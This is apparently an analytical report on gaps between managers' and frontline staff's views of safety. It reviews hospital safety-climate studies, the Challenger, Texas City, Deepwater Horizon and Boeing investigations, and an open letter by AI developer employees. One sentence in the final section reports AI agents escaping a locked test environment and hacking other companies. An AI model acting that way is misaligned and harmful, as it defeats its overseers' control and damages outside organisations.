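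*Patient Safety Climate* (Nelson, Stone and colleagues, 2011) may be another exception. It compared quality directors with infection preventionists, the staff who work to stop infections spreading, in 149 California hospitals where both had replied. Quality directors probably work more closely with senior managers, but they rated senior management's engagement lower than the infection preventionists did, at 20.4 against 21.4. However, the difference was small, and neither group consists of executives or bedside staff.

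### Professions and departments

Some of the widest differences in hospital surveys are between doctors and nurses. Thomas, Sexton and Helmreich (2003), in *Discrepant attitudes about teamwork among critical care nurses and physicians*, surveyed 90 physicians and 230 nurses in eight intensive care units in the Houston area. Of the physicians, 73% rated collaboration and communication with nurses as high or very high, but only 33% of the nurses rated collaboration with physicians that highly. Nurses were also more likely to report that speaking up was difficult, that disagreements were not properly resolved, and that others did not welcome their input. The response rate was 71% for nurses and 40% for physicians.

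The 40-point difference is far larger than the average gap between ranks, but the two are not directly comparable because each group was rating the other. Both groups could be right if nurses cooperate well with physicians who do not cooperate well with them. A later study partly avoids this problem by comparing how both groups rated surgeons. In *Operating room teamwork among physicians and nurses*, Makary, Sexton and colleagues (2006) gave the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire to operating room staff in 60 hospitals, and 77% replied. Surgeons rated their collaboration with other surgeons as high or very high 85% of the time, while nurses rated their collaboration with surgeons that highly 48% of the time. However, surgeons may well treat each other better than they treat nurses.

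These differences may also not be entirely horizontal, since a surgeon has more authority in the operating room than a theatre nurse even when neither is a manager. Thomas and colleagues list status and authority among the possible causes, along with gender, training and the cultures of the two professions. In Sexton's earlier *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation*, teamwork ratings followed the traditional hierarchy of the operating room. Surgeons, including those still in training, rated teamwork high, senior anaesthetists rated it lower, and surgical nurses rated it lower still. An organisation chart of who manages whom would not show this kind of rank.

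Nurses and physicians differ less on safety climate more broadly. In *Patient Safety Climate in 92 US Hospitals*, frontline nurses and physicians differed by only 2.1 points overall. Nurses were more negative about their unit's support and recognition for safety efforts, and physicians showed slightly more fear of shame. On the other dimensions, the difference depended on where people worked. In *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on working conditions, leadership, and safety climate*, physicians were more positive than nurses on seven of 14 scales, including staffing and management support, while nurses were more positive on communication openness and handoffs.

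In both Chinese surveys, physicians were more negative overall than nurses. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because Chinese physicians are more closely involved in care and more exposed to patients' complaints when something goes wrong. The direction of the doctor–nurse difference is not reliably the same across countries.

Department can matter more than profession. In Norwegian surgical departments, Haugen and colleagues found that anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists gave higher scores than surgeons and operating theatre nurses. Ancillary staff gave the lowest scores despite being furthest from the patients, which is evidence against a simple rule that people are more critical the closer they are to the hazard.

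Emergency department staff rated safety lowest in the 92 US hospitals, and staff in non-clinical areas rated it highest. Emergency departments also did worst in the 54 Chinese hospitals, where 9.6% of their answers were problematic after adjustment, compared with 6.8% in obstetrics and gynaecology. That 2.8-point gap is about as large as the gap between managers and physicians in the same survey. In Austria, however, medical, surgical and operating areas scored almost identically. A manager from a calm department and a nurse from an emergency room may therefore disagree as much because of where they work as because of their rank, so it is fairer to compare managers with staff in their own departments.

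### How well the pattern holds up

In surveys from the United States, Austria and China, managers as a group rate safety more favorably overall than frontline staff do. The pattern appears with several questionnaires, so it does not depend on the wording of any one of them.

| Survey | Setting | Response rate | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, 2002 round | 12 Californian hospitals | 45% | Gap of 4.7 points |
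| Singer, Falwell and colleagues | 92 US hospitals | 52% | Gap of 4.8 points |
| Shanghai survey | 6 Chinese hospitals | 75% | Gap of 2.8 points to physicians, 1.4 to nurses |
| Zhou and colleagues | 54 Chinese hospitals | 87% | Gap of 2.7 points to physicians, 1.4 to nurses |
| Glarcher and colleagues | Austrian hospitals, nurses and midwives | 19% | Gap of 0.29 standard deviations |
| Quach and colleagues | 56 US nursing homes | 26% | Gap of a third to half a standard deviation, on two subjects |

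The evidence in the six rows is less varied than it looks. The first four surveys all used versions of the Stanford questionnaire, and the two American teams shared some researchers, as did the two Chinese teams. The surveys also included few managers, with 47 in the Shanghai survey and about 120 in the survey of 54 hospitals. An average gap across many hospitals is a poor guide to the gap at any one of them, where a few executives may determine the leadership score.

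More recent data show the same pattern. In 2023, the survey company Press Ganey asked more than a million employees of 200 health systems 19 questions about safety culture. Senior managers were the most positive group and security workers the least, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How 13 roles rate their hospital's safety culture*. The figures come from a vendor's own survey, but the sample is very large.

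AHRQ's comparison database also breaks its scores down by staff position. For the 2024 results, 61,767 people in 94 hospitals answered an extra set of questions on workplace safety. Slightly under half of them agreed that their hospital deals properly with aggression from patients and visitors. AONL's *Staff say hospitals inadequately address workplace violence*, a notice from an association of nurse leaders, reports that the figure was 38% among aides and nursing assistants, the lowest of any group. A survey that treated everyone below management as one group would have hidden that difference.

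## Do survey scores and perception gaps predict harm?

Hospitals where frontline staff report a better safety climate tend to have fewer patient complications. The association is modest, and about a quarter of the studies that looked for it found none. Much less is known about the gap between managers' and staff's scores. Researchers have compared how well each group's scores predict harm, but those comparisons don't show whether the disagreement itself is dangerous.

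### Do better scores go with fewer injured patients?

*The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest recent survey of the evidence. It covers 34 studies, mostly of hospitals, and in 26 of them (76%) better scores were associated with less harm. That count doesn't show how large the association is, and a study could be included in it even if most of its results showed no link. One of the 26 covered 44 neonatal intensive care units and found a link with only one of nine outcomes, infections. Vikan and colleagues considered the studies too dissimilar to pool. A 2013 review pooled ten studies and found no significant association.

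The large American studies are more informative. Many of them measure harm with AHRQ's Patient Safety Indicators, which use hospital discharge records to count complications that better care might have prevented, such as bed sores, infections and bleeding after surgery.

*Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* (Singer, Lin and colleagues, 2009) compared 91 hospitals' 2004 results on the Stanford survey with these indicators for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals with a better safety climate had fewer complications, and so did hospitals where staff feared shame and blame less. The link with bed sores was especially strong, according to AHRQ's *Hospitals with better safety climates have fewer events that can potentially harm*.

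Rosen and colleagues (2010) used a version of the same questionnaire in 30 Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and found no relation between overall climate and complications. They did find five links between individual dimensions and individual complications, such as between fear of blame and bed sores. But if they tested all 143 pairs of the 11 dimensions and 13 complications, about seven would be expected to look significant by chance.

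This null result is weaker evidence than it seems. VA hospitals did differ in climate, with problematic answers ranging from 12.0% to 23.7% in *An Overview of Patient Safety Climate in the VA*. But with only 30 hospitals, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.25, a study of that size would find no significant correlation roughly three times in four.

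Mardon and colleagues (2010) analysed more than 56,000 responses to the original US survey from 179 hospitals. Higher scores went with lower complication rates on nearly all of the 15 climate measures, and seven of these associations were significant. Their standardised coefficients ran from −0.15 to −0.41, meaning that a hospital one standard deviation above average on such a measure had a complication rate that many standard deviations below average. Even at the top of that range, climate would account for only about a sixth of the variation in complication rates between hospitals.

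Hansen, Williams and Singer, in *Perceptions of Hospital Safety Climate and Incidence of Readmission*, studied readmissions within 30 days at 67 hospitals. A share of problematic survey answers ten percentage points lower was associated with about 1.2 fewer readmissions per 100 heart attack patients and 1.6 fewer per 100 heart failure patients, compared with averages of 19.9 and 24.0. Ten points is most of the gap between the best and the worst VA hospital, so a large difference in climate was associated with only a small difference in readmissions. They found no significant association for pneumonia.

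Results for deaths are mixed. Among the studies that Vikan and colleagues list, a study of 171 American hospitals found no association between climate and deaths within 30 days, and neither did a study of surgical services at 52 hospitals. But in 20 Norwegian hospitals, worse climate scores were associated with more deaths within seven days. Deaths are a trustworthy measure because they are hard to hide, but an imprecise one because most people who die in hospital die of the illness that brought them there.

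The largest correlations come from the smallest samples. Across seven hospitals in Minnesota, teamwork between units had a correlation of −0.96 with infections after colon surgery. *Association between patient safety culture, adverse events, and essential practices during childbirth* reports significant results from only six Brazilian maternity hospitals, using one-sided tests. With six hospitals, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant, so a study that small will report either a very large correlation or no significant one.

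### Whose answers carry the association?

In the studies by Singer, Lin and colleagues, Rosen and colleagues, and Hansen and colleagues, frontline staff's answers tracked harm better than senior managers' did. Hansen and colleagues give figures for both groups. The table converts these into extra readmissions per 100 patients for each ten-point increase in problematic answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

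| Readmissions after | Frontline staff's answers | Senior managers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.2) | 0.1 (−0.5 to 0.8) |
| Heart failure | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.9) | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.4) |

Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that frontline staff are more accurate. They may be right, but although only staff's answers have a significant association, the intervals for staff and managers overlap. Assuming the estimates are independent, neither difference between staff and managers quite reaches the usual threshold for significance.

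Managers' scores are also less reliable because fewer managers replied. Each hospital in the study had replies from between 6 and 98 senior managers, compared with between 17 and 434 frontline staff. If 5% of the variation in answers lies between hospitals, as Sorra and Dyer found with another questionnaire, an average of six answers has a reliability of only 0.24, meaning that most of its variation is noise. Noise in a predictor pulls its estimated effect towards zero, so managers' scores could appear to predict less even if managers judge their hospital as well as nurses do. The other two studies used the same questionnaire and probably had the same problem, so their agreement adds less evidence than it would if their methods differed.

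Hansen and colleagues also predicted that nurses' answers would track readmissions for heart failure, because these patients depend on nurses' discharge instructions, and that physicians' answers would track readmissions after heart attacks. The significance tests matched both predictions, but the physicians' estimates for the two conditions were nearly the same, at 0.8 and 0.7 readmissions per ten points. This is slim evidence for the reasonable idea that people judge best what they see for themselves.

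### Other explanations for the link

Harm might worsen the safety climate rather than result from it. Staff on a ward that has just lost a patient to a drug error will probably give gloomier survey answers the following month. In the study by Mardon and colleagues, the complications date from 2005 and most of the survey answers from 2005 and 2006, so some of the harm came first. Hansen and colleagues only partly avoid this problem by measuring climate about a year before the readmissions, although they argue that this deals with it. If a hospital's readmission rate is high every year, earlier failures could have lowered the survey scores, and the same weaknesses would then cause the later readmissions.

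A third factor, such as a shortage of nurses, could also produce both bad scores and bad outcomes. Another study on Vikan and colleagues' list, of 600 American hospitals and more than 850,000 patients, found that better climate scores went with fewer deaths. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of nurses' working environment, the climate score no longer predicted deaths. In 35 Swiss hospitals, climate did not predict any of six kinds of harm, but nurses who more often had to leave care undone for lack of time reported more infections, pneumonia and medication errors. Climate may still matter, since it may be one way good staffing protects patients, but a hospital that improves its scores without hiring anyone may see no benefit.

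Shared-source bias arises when the same people supply both the climate score and the count of harm. In *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*, for example, Shabani, Moen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 321 production workers at four Tanzanian companies about safety climate and their own injuries in the past year. Among workers who gave management's commitment to safety a low score, 80% reported an injury, compared with 27% of those who gave it a good score. Bad management may well cause injuries, but an injured worker will also think less of his managers, and someone in a bad mood may remember more injuries and give lower scores.

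In seven of the 34 studies Vikan and colleagues reviewed, the nurses who rated the climate also estimated from memory how often patients had come to harm. Six of the seven found an association between climate and harm. So did 20 of the other 27, or 74%, compared with 76% of all 34. Shared-source bias may therefore inflate some results, but it can't explain the overall pattern.

Under-reporting of harm probably has the opposite effect and hides some of the benefit of a good climate. A complication counts only if someone records it, and frightened staff record fewer. A substantial minority of VA employees said they would not report an error, most often for fear of retaliation, according to PSNet's *Psychological safety and error reporting within Veterans Health Administration hospitals* (2015). If a hospital removes this fear, its recorded errors may rise even as its actual errors fall.

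Researchers examined almost 10,000 patient charts from 62 American emergency departments. Departments with a better safety climate had no fewer preventable injuries, but they had 1.8 times as many recorded near misses that someone had caught in time. Their staff may have caught more errors, or may only have recorded more of them.

Both high and low reporting rates are therefore hard to interpret. *Exploring relationships between hospital patient safety culture and Consumer Reports safety scores* found higher readmission rates in American hospitals whose staff said they reported events more often. *Do perceived working conditions and patient safety culture correlate with objective workload* found the opposite correlation in one German university hospital, at −0.59 for physicians' answers. Research on psychological safety has the same ambiguity. The systematic review *Psychological safety and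 patient safety* found a significant relationship with patient outcomes in five of nine papers but could draw no clear conclusion, partly because a team that reports many problems may have either high or low psychological safety.

### Does the gap predict anything by itself?

Imagine four hospitals whose leaders are all equally content:

| Hospital | Leaders' score | Staff's score | Perception gap | Complications per 1,000 patients |
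|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | +10 | 4 |
| B | 90 | 70 | +20 | 5 |
| C | 90 | 60 | +30 | 6 |
| D | 90 | 50 | +40 | 7 |

In this table, the gap and the staff score both predict complications perfectly, because the gap is always 90 minus the staff score. The table therefore shows that hospitals with lower staff scores have more complications, but it can't show whether disagreement between leaders and staff itself harms patients.

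In reality leaders' scores do vary, but the gap still mixes two quantities together. Let *H* be harm, *L* the leaders' score and *S* the staff's score. To find out whether the gap adds anything to the staff score, a researcher could fit

*H* = *a* + *bS* + *c*(*L* − *S*)

which rearranges to

*H* = *a* + (*b* − *c*)*S* + *cL*.

The coefficient of the gap, *c*, is also the coefficient of the leaders' score when the staff score is held constant. It is positive if, among hospitals whose staff give the same score, those whose leaders give higher scores harm more patients. A regression on the gap alone can't test this, because it forces the two scores to have equal and opposite coefficients.

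It is better to enter both scores separately and add their interaction, which is the two scores multiplied together:

*H* = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>*L* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*S* + *b*<sub>3</sub>*LS*.

Each additional point on the leaders' score now changes harm by *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>*S*, so leaders' optimism can matter more in hospitals where staff are unhappy. A hypothetical example is *H* = 8 + 0.10*L* − 0.05*S* − 0.001*LS*.

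| Leaders' score | Staff's score | Perception gap | Expected complications per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | +10 | 5.8 |
| 60 | 50 | +10 | 8.5 |
| 90 | 50 | +40 | 10.0 |
| 60 | 80 | −20 | 5.2 |

Looking only at the gaps would hide differences in complications. The first two hospitals have the same gap, but the second has almost 50% more complications. Hospitals with contented leaders have 1.5 more complications where staff score 50 (10.0 against 8.5), but only 0.6 more where staff score 80 (5.8 against 5.2).

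To test whether disagreement is harmful in *both* directions, a researcher also needs the squares of the two scores, because (*L* − *S*)² = *L*² − 2*LS* + *S*². The full version, called polynomial regression, needs data from many hospitals or teams, so a single organisation with one leadership score and one staff score can't run it.

Gaps are also noisier than the scores they come from. If both scores vary equally between hospitals, the reliability of the gap is the average reliability of the two scores minus their correlation, divided by one minus that correlation. Suppose the staff score has a reliability of 0.9, the leaders' score has a reliability of 0.6, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The gap's reliability is then (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, lower than either score's.

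Singer, Lin and colleagues came closest to testing the gap in hospitals. Some of their models included separate measures for senior managers and frontline staff, and the managers' measure did not predict complications. If those models held the staff score constant, this is also a null result for the gap. Hansen and colleagues fitted a separate model for each group, so their figures can't show whether the gap predicts outcomes.

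Researchers who study ordinary work teams have tested the effects of disagreement more directly. In *Do You See What We See?* (2009), Gibson, Cooper and Conger compared leaders' and members' views of whether the team was meeting its goals and how constructively it handled conflict. Teams performed worse when the two views were further apart, and the effect was strongest when the team had the more favourable view. In *When Managers and Their Teams Disagree* (2011), Bashshur, Hernández and González-Romá followed more than 150 teams over time and used polynomial regression to compare managers' and teams' views of how well the organisation supported the team. Disagreement was again associated with worse performance, even after accounting for the two views themselves, but the effect was strongest when the manager had the more favourable view.

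These results suggest that disagreement itself can matter, but the two studies differ on which direction of gap is worse. This may be because the worst case depends on who has to act. A team won't change how it works if it wrongly believes it is meeting its goals, and a manager won't provide more support if they wrongly believe the team has enough. Hospital staffing and equipment resemble the second case because managers control the budget, so a positive gap would be more worrying there. That is a guess, since neither study measured safety or injuries.

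The evidence conflicts on whether disagreement among frontline staff themselves predicts harm. Vikan and colleagues report that in 44 Californian neonatal intensive care units, babies had shorter stays and lower odds of infection where staff agreed more closely about the safety climate. The dissertation *The missing link* found that in a national sample of hospitals, neither the level of the safety climate nor the strength of agreement about it predicted injuries to staff or patients' outcomes after surgery.

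### What may hospitals claim?

A hospital can treat a poor score from its frontline staff as a reason to look for harm, but it should not take reassurance from a good score from its managers. In large American samples, better scores go with somewhat fewer complications and readmissions. However, nearly all the studies are observational and staffing may explain much of the link, so a hospital can't promise that raising its score will prevent injuries.

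A wide perception gap gives executives evidence that their own impression of the wards can't replace asking the people who work there. But nobody has shown that closing the gap makes patients safer, so it is a poor target. A hospital could close its gap by persuading managers to give lower safety ratings, without reducing the danger to patients.

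## What did accident investigators find in other hazardous industries?

Investigators of the Challenger and Texas City disasters found that managers were more confident about safety than the people who did the work. An expert panel described a similar divide at Boeing but published no figures. A survey on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig recorded the crew's worries, but there were no executives' answers to compare them with. AI developers resemble these engineering organizations as much as they resemble hospitals. Hospitals harm patients often enough to count the cases, but a refinery or a space agency can go years without a disaster and so has little evidence to test its confidence against.

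### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

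Feynman did not run a survey. He read the records of the reviews that cleared each flight, and he interviewed managers and engineers, some of them informally. His figures therefore don't show how many people held each view. He gives the most detail on the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
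| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers disagreed among themselves. Rocketdyne's figure was ten times management's, but Marshall's was 33 times Rocketdyne's.

Feynman also estimated the risk of engine failure himself. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, this meant a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission, before counting the faults NASA already knew about.

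NASA's managers argued in a 1985 document that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He suggested that managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. In the first case, the engineers' opinion differed from management's official position, but the managers' private views could have been much closer to the engineers'.

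Managers had also grown used to warning signs. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket a third of the way through its radius. Officials took this as "a safety factor of three", because seals in tests had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. He found that standards had not slipped in the same way among the people who checked the flight software, where a separate team tested each release as a suspicious customer would.

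NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, or about one loss per 68 missions. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in that many missions would have been about one in a million.

The commission's chairman, William Rogers, tried to persuade Feynman to soften his criticism, according to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*. Feynman threatened to resign, and the commission published his findings as an appendix. NASA redesigned the booster joints and resumed flights in September 1988.

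### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. After a fatal accident in September 2004, the refinery's manager, Don Parus, had commissioned a survey to learn the "brutal facts" about employees' attitudes. He received the results in January 2005. Workers ranked "making money" first and "people" last among management's priorities, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*.

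After the explosion, BP set up and paid for an independent panel at the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. In May 2006 it gave staff and contractors an anonymous survey of 65 statements, and 7,451 of 10,298 people (72%) replied. To protect respondents, the panel did not report results for any group of fewer than 15 people.

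The table shows the percentage of operators, who run the equipment, and of operations managers who disagreed with two statements. The first was that after an incident, management cares more about correcting hazards than about assigning blame. The second was that people can challenge refinery management over process safety without fear. The gap is the operators' percentage minus the managers', so a positive gap means managers answered more favorably.

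| Refinery | Hazards before blame: operators | Managers | Gap | Can challenge management: operators | Managers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo | 50 | 5 | 45 | 52 | 24 | 28 |
| Texas City | 46 | 17 | 29 | 43 | 22 | 21 |
| Whiting | 25 | 7 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Carson | 16 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| Cherry Point | 7 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 10 | 4 |

These gaps are much wider than the average gap in American hospitals, although two selected questions are not comparable with the average of a whole questionnaire. At Cherry Point, one question showed a small gap in the opposite direction, with 1% of operators and 5% of operations managers disagreeing that the refinery's culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns.

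Toledo's managers often knew what their workers thought but believed the workers were wrong. Workers told the panel that equipment went unrepaired for lack of money, and managers replied that maintenance was good and its budget had risen every year since 2002. Telling managers that workers see risk differently may therefore not be enough to bring their views closer together.

The survey did not cover BP's executives in London, but the Baker panel interviewed them and found that they had taken a falling injury rate as a sign that the refineries were safe. That rate mostly reflects slips, falls and similar accidents, and is a poor measure of explosion risk. BP also combined the refineries' figures as it passed them up, so the data that formally reached senior levels no longer showed how each refinery was doing. The divide at BP was therefore between headquarters and the refineries as well as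 between managers and operators.

The panel published its report, including the survey results. According to The Independent, it made ten recommendations and BP agreed to adopt them all, including five years of checks by an independent monitor. The panel's remit excluded the causes of the explosion, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated. The Board blamed organisational and safety failings at every level of BP.

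### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico. In March 2010 Transocean had Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and rigs, assess the safety culture on board. Two inspectors spent 12 to 16 March on the rig and held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to Parker Waichman LLP, a law firm that summarised the press reports. On 20 April the rig exploded, killing 11 people.

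*Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010), a New York Times article published three months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, described a previously confidential survey of the rig's workers. Workers told inspectors that they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig", and many feared reprisals if they reported mistakes. Some said that equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance.

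Transocean's summary called safety management on the rig relatively strong overall and said that workers thought well of the managers on board. According to another passage, quoted in Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010), almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the matter was "within the immediate control of the rig". The crew seem to have trusted the people they worked with more than the people on shore who set budgets and schedules, which helps to reconcile these findings with their complaints.

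Nobody can calculate a perception gap from this survey, because the inspectors did not publish matching answers from Transocean's executives. They also seem to have spoken only to Transocean staff, although 47 of the 126 people on the rig when it exploded worked for other companies. The explosion came five weeks after the visit, which left little time to write up the survey and act on it, so the case is weak evidence that executives ignored a warning.

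### Boeing, 2024

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of how Boeing manages safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, chose the experts. They worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and reported in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. They held more than 250 interviews, some with FAA staff, and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. They also analysed seven surveys of Boeing's workforce that the company and two of its unions had already carried out.

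The panel observed "a disconnect" over safety culture between senior management and the rest of the organisation. It was particularly concerned about the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised to protect their independence, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate against them through pay or the ranking that decides who is laid off first. Some interviewees doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them.

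The report doesn't show how wide the disconnect was. The panel sorted survey answers into positive and negative but relied mainly on qualitative analysis, and it published no scores by rank. Its members had signed non-disclosure agreements that kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

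Part of the disconnect was that many employees could not explain Boeing's safety culture efforts. Most had a weak grasp of terms such as "just culture", although some could point to daily activities that fitted them. This is poorer evidence of danger than the fear of retaliation, because an engineer who has never heard the term may still report every fault she finds. The panel had firmer evidence about Boeing's priorities. Company policy called safety the "top priority" until August 2023, yet product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

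The report went to the FAA and congressional committees and was publicly available. The panel asked Boeing to produce an action plan within six months and to run regular safety culture surveys, with leaders tracking each correction until it was complete. The FAA said it would make sure Boeing addressed all 53 recommendations, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*.

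### The trouble with starting from disasters

All four cases are well known because something terrible happened. They can't show how often companies with the same gap had no accident, and without that number nobody can say whether a gap is a warning. Suppose that out of 1,000 imaginary companies ten have a disaster, and investigators find a wide gap at eight of the ten. That sounds damning, but it is compatible with both rows of this table:

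| | Companies with a wide gap | Disasters among them | Companies with a narrow gap | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps are dangerous | 500 | 8 (1.6%) | 500 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Wide gaps are merely common | 800 | 8 (1%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |

Investigators see only the disasters, which are the same in both rows. The second row is a serious possibility, since managers in most hospital surveys also give a more favorable account than staff do.

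Hindsight makes the problem worse. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from Challenger, Boeing and other disasters, and argues that people knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act on them. That may be true of each case, but in any organisation with thousands of engineers, someone is probably worried about almost every component, and after an accident investigators look for the person who was worried about the one that failed. Staff answered the first Texas City survey and the Deepwater Horizon survey before the accidents, so this objection does not apply to them. The selection problem still does, since few outsiders would have heard of either survey if there had been no explosion.

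BP's five refineries offer a partial comparison, because the Baker panel surveyed all of them and only Texas City had suffered the explosion. The two with the narrowest gaps on blame, Carson and Cherry Point, also had the cultures the panel praised most. But Toledo had wider gaps than Texas City on both questions in the table and had not had a comparable disaster. A fire at Toledo did kill two workers in 2022, but that was 16 years after the survey, too long for the survey to count as a prediction. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects the fire with Texas City as a case of lessons not learned. The survey was also taken 14 months after the Texas City explosion, and grief, a six-month shutdown and a large repair programme could have changed people's answers there.

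British inspectors visited four of Transocean's North Sea rigs in 2009 and found good training but also a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. None of the four later had a disaster like the Deepwater Horizon's.

The FAA's safety office surveyed its staff in 2022, although no accident there had prompted it. The National Academies committee reports that staff saw the office as more defensive and less constructive than senior managers wanted it to be. However, only 30% replied, and managers were describing their ideal, so they might have described the actual office just as staff did.

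### Disagreement about the danger and disagreement about the company

The four cases do not all concern the same kind of disagreement:

| Case | What the evidence covers | Who gave the better account | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Hazard belief | Managers | A factor of about 1,000 |
| Texas City | Climate perception and psychological safety | Managers | 29 and 21 points on the two questions above |
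| Deepwater Horizon | Climate perception and psychological safety | Unknown, as executives' answers are missing | Unknown |
| Boeing | Climate perception and psychological safety | Apparently senior managers | Not published |

Challenger is the only case with a clear gap in hazard belief, and even there the two kinds of belief overlap. The engineers were estimating the danger of the shuttle as NASA built, inspected and launched it, so a low opinion of NASA's inspections would have raised their estimates. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is an estimate of the chance that the company's next model will cause serious harm. But an executive who tells journalists that AI could kill many people is usually talking about the whole industry, including rivals whose precautions he may think are worse than his own company's.

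Investigators did not find leaders in any of these cases who thought the technology more dangerous than their staff did, so the cases offer no direct precedent for an AI developer whose leaders do. The closest is Texas City, where the explosion happened even though some of the people in charge had been plainly worried. The refinery's manager had asked for the brutal facts and received them, and the site's safety plan for 2005 listed among its key risks that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

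## What is known about how leaders and staff at AI developers see risk?

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a survey comparing how its leaders and its staff rate its safety. The public evidence consists of open letters, social media posts, interviews and leaks. It suggests that senior people are at least as worried about the technology as junior people. The evidence about how well the companies handle the danger comes mostly from unhappy staff, and nobody has published executives' answers to the same questions.

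### Who signed Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several AI developers published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" this work. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement doesn't call for any company to slow down now.

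By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The programmer akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Most signatories who gave a job title were engineers or researchers, but the list also includes a recruiter and an account executive.

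The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough calculation of the share of each company's employees who had signed by that evening:

| Company | Share who had signed | Signatories | Employees, according to LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The last row probably overstates support at Google DeepMind, because some of the 199 signatories work in other parts of Google.

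Leaders seem to have signed the statement more often than staff. At Anthropic, the chief executive and at least four other co-founders signed, compared with about one employee in ten. Across the three companies, 4% of employees signed, and thezvi thinks the share was far higher among the best-known people. He also suspects that the organisers concentrated on these people, which could produce the same pattern even if leaders and staff held the same beliefs. For example, suppose half of each group is worried. If the organisers telephone every leader, 60% of the worried leaders might sign. If staff only hear about the statement from colleagues, perhaps 10% of the worried staff would sign. The signing rates would then be 30% for leaders and 5% for staff.

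Nobody can calculate signing rates by rank from the list alone. On the first day, 267 signatories (24%) were anonymous. Many others gave no job title or called themselves "Member of Technical Staff", which at Anthropic and OpenAI can mean a new engineer or a very senior one.

A signature is also weak evidence of how worried a person is. Thezvi praises the statement for its careful wording, which let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Signatories expressed very different views in their public comments. One Anthropic engineer did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. A manager at the same company saw "a very dark future ahead of us if we don't get this right". A data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were most likely.

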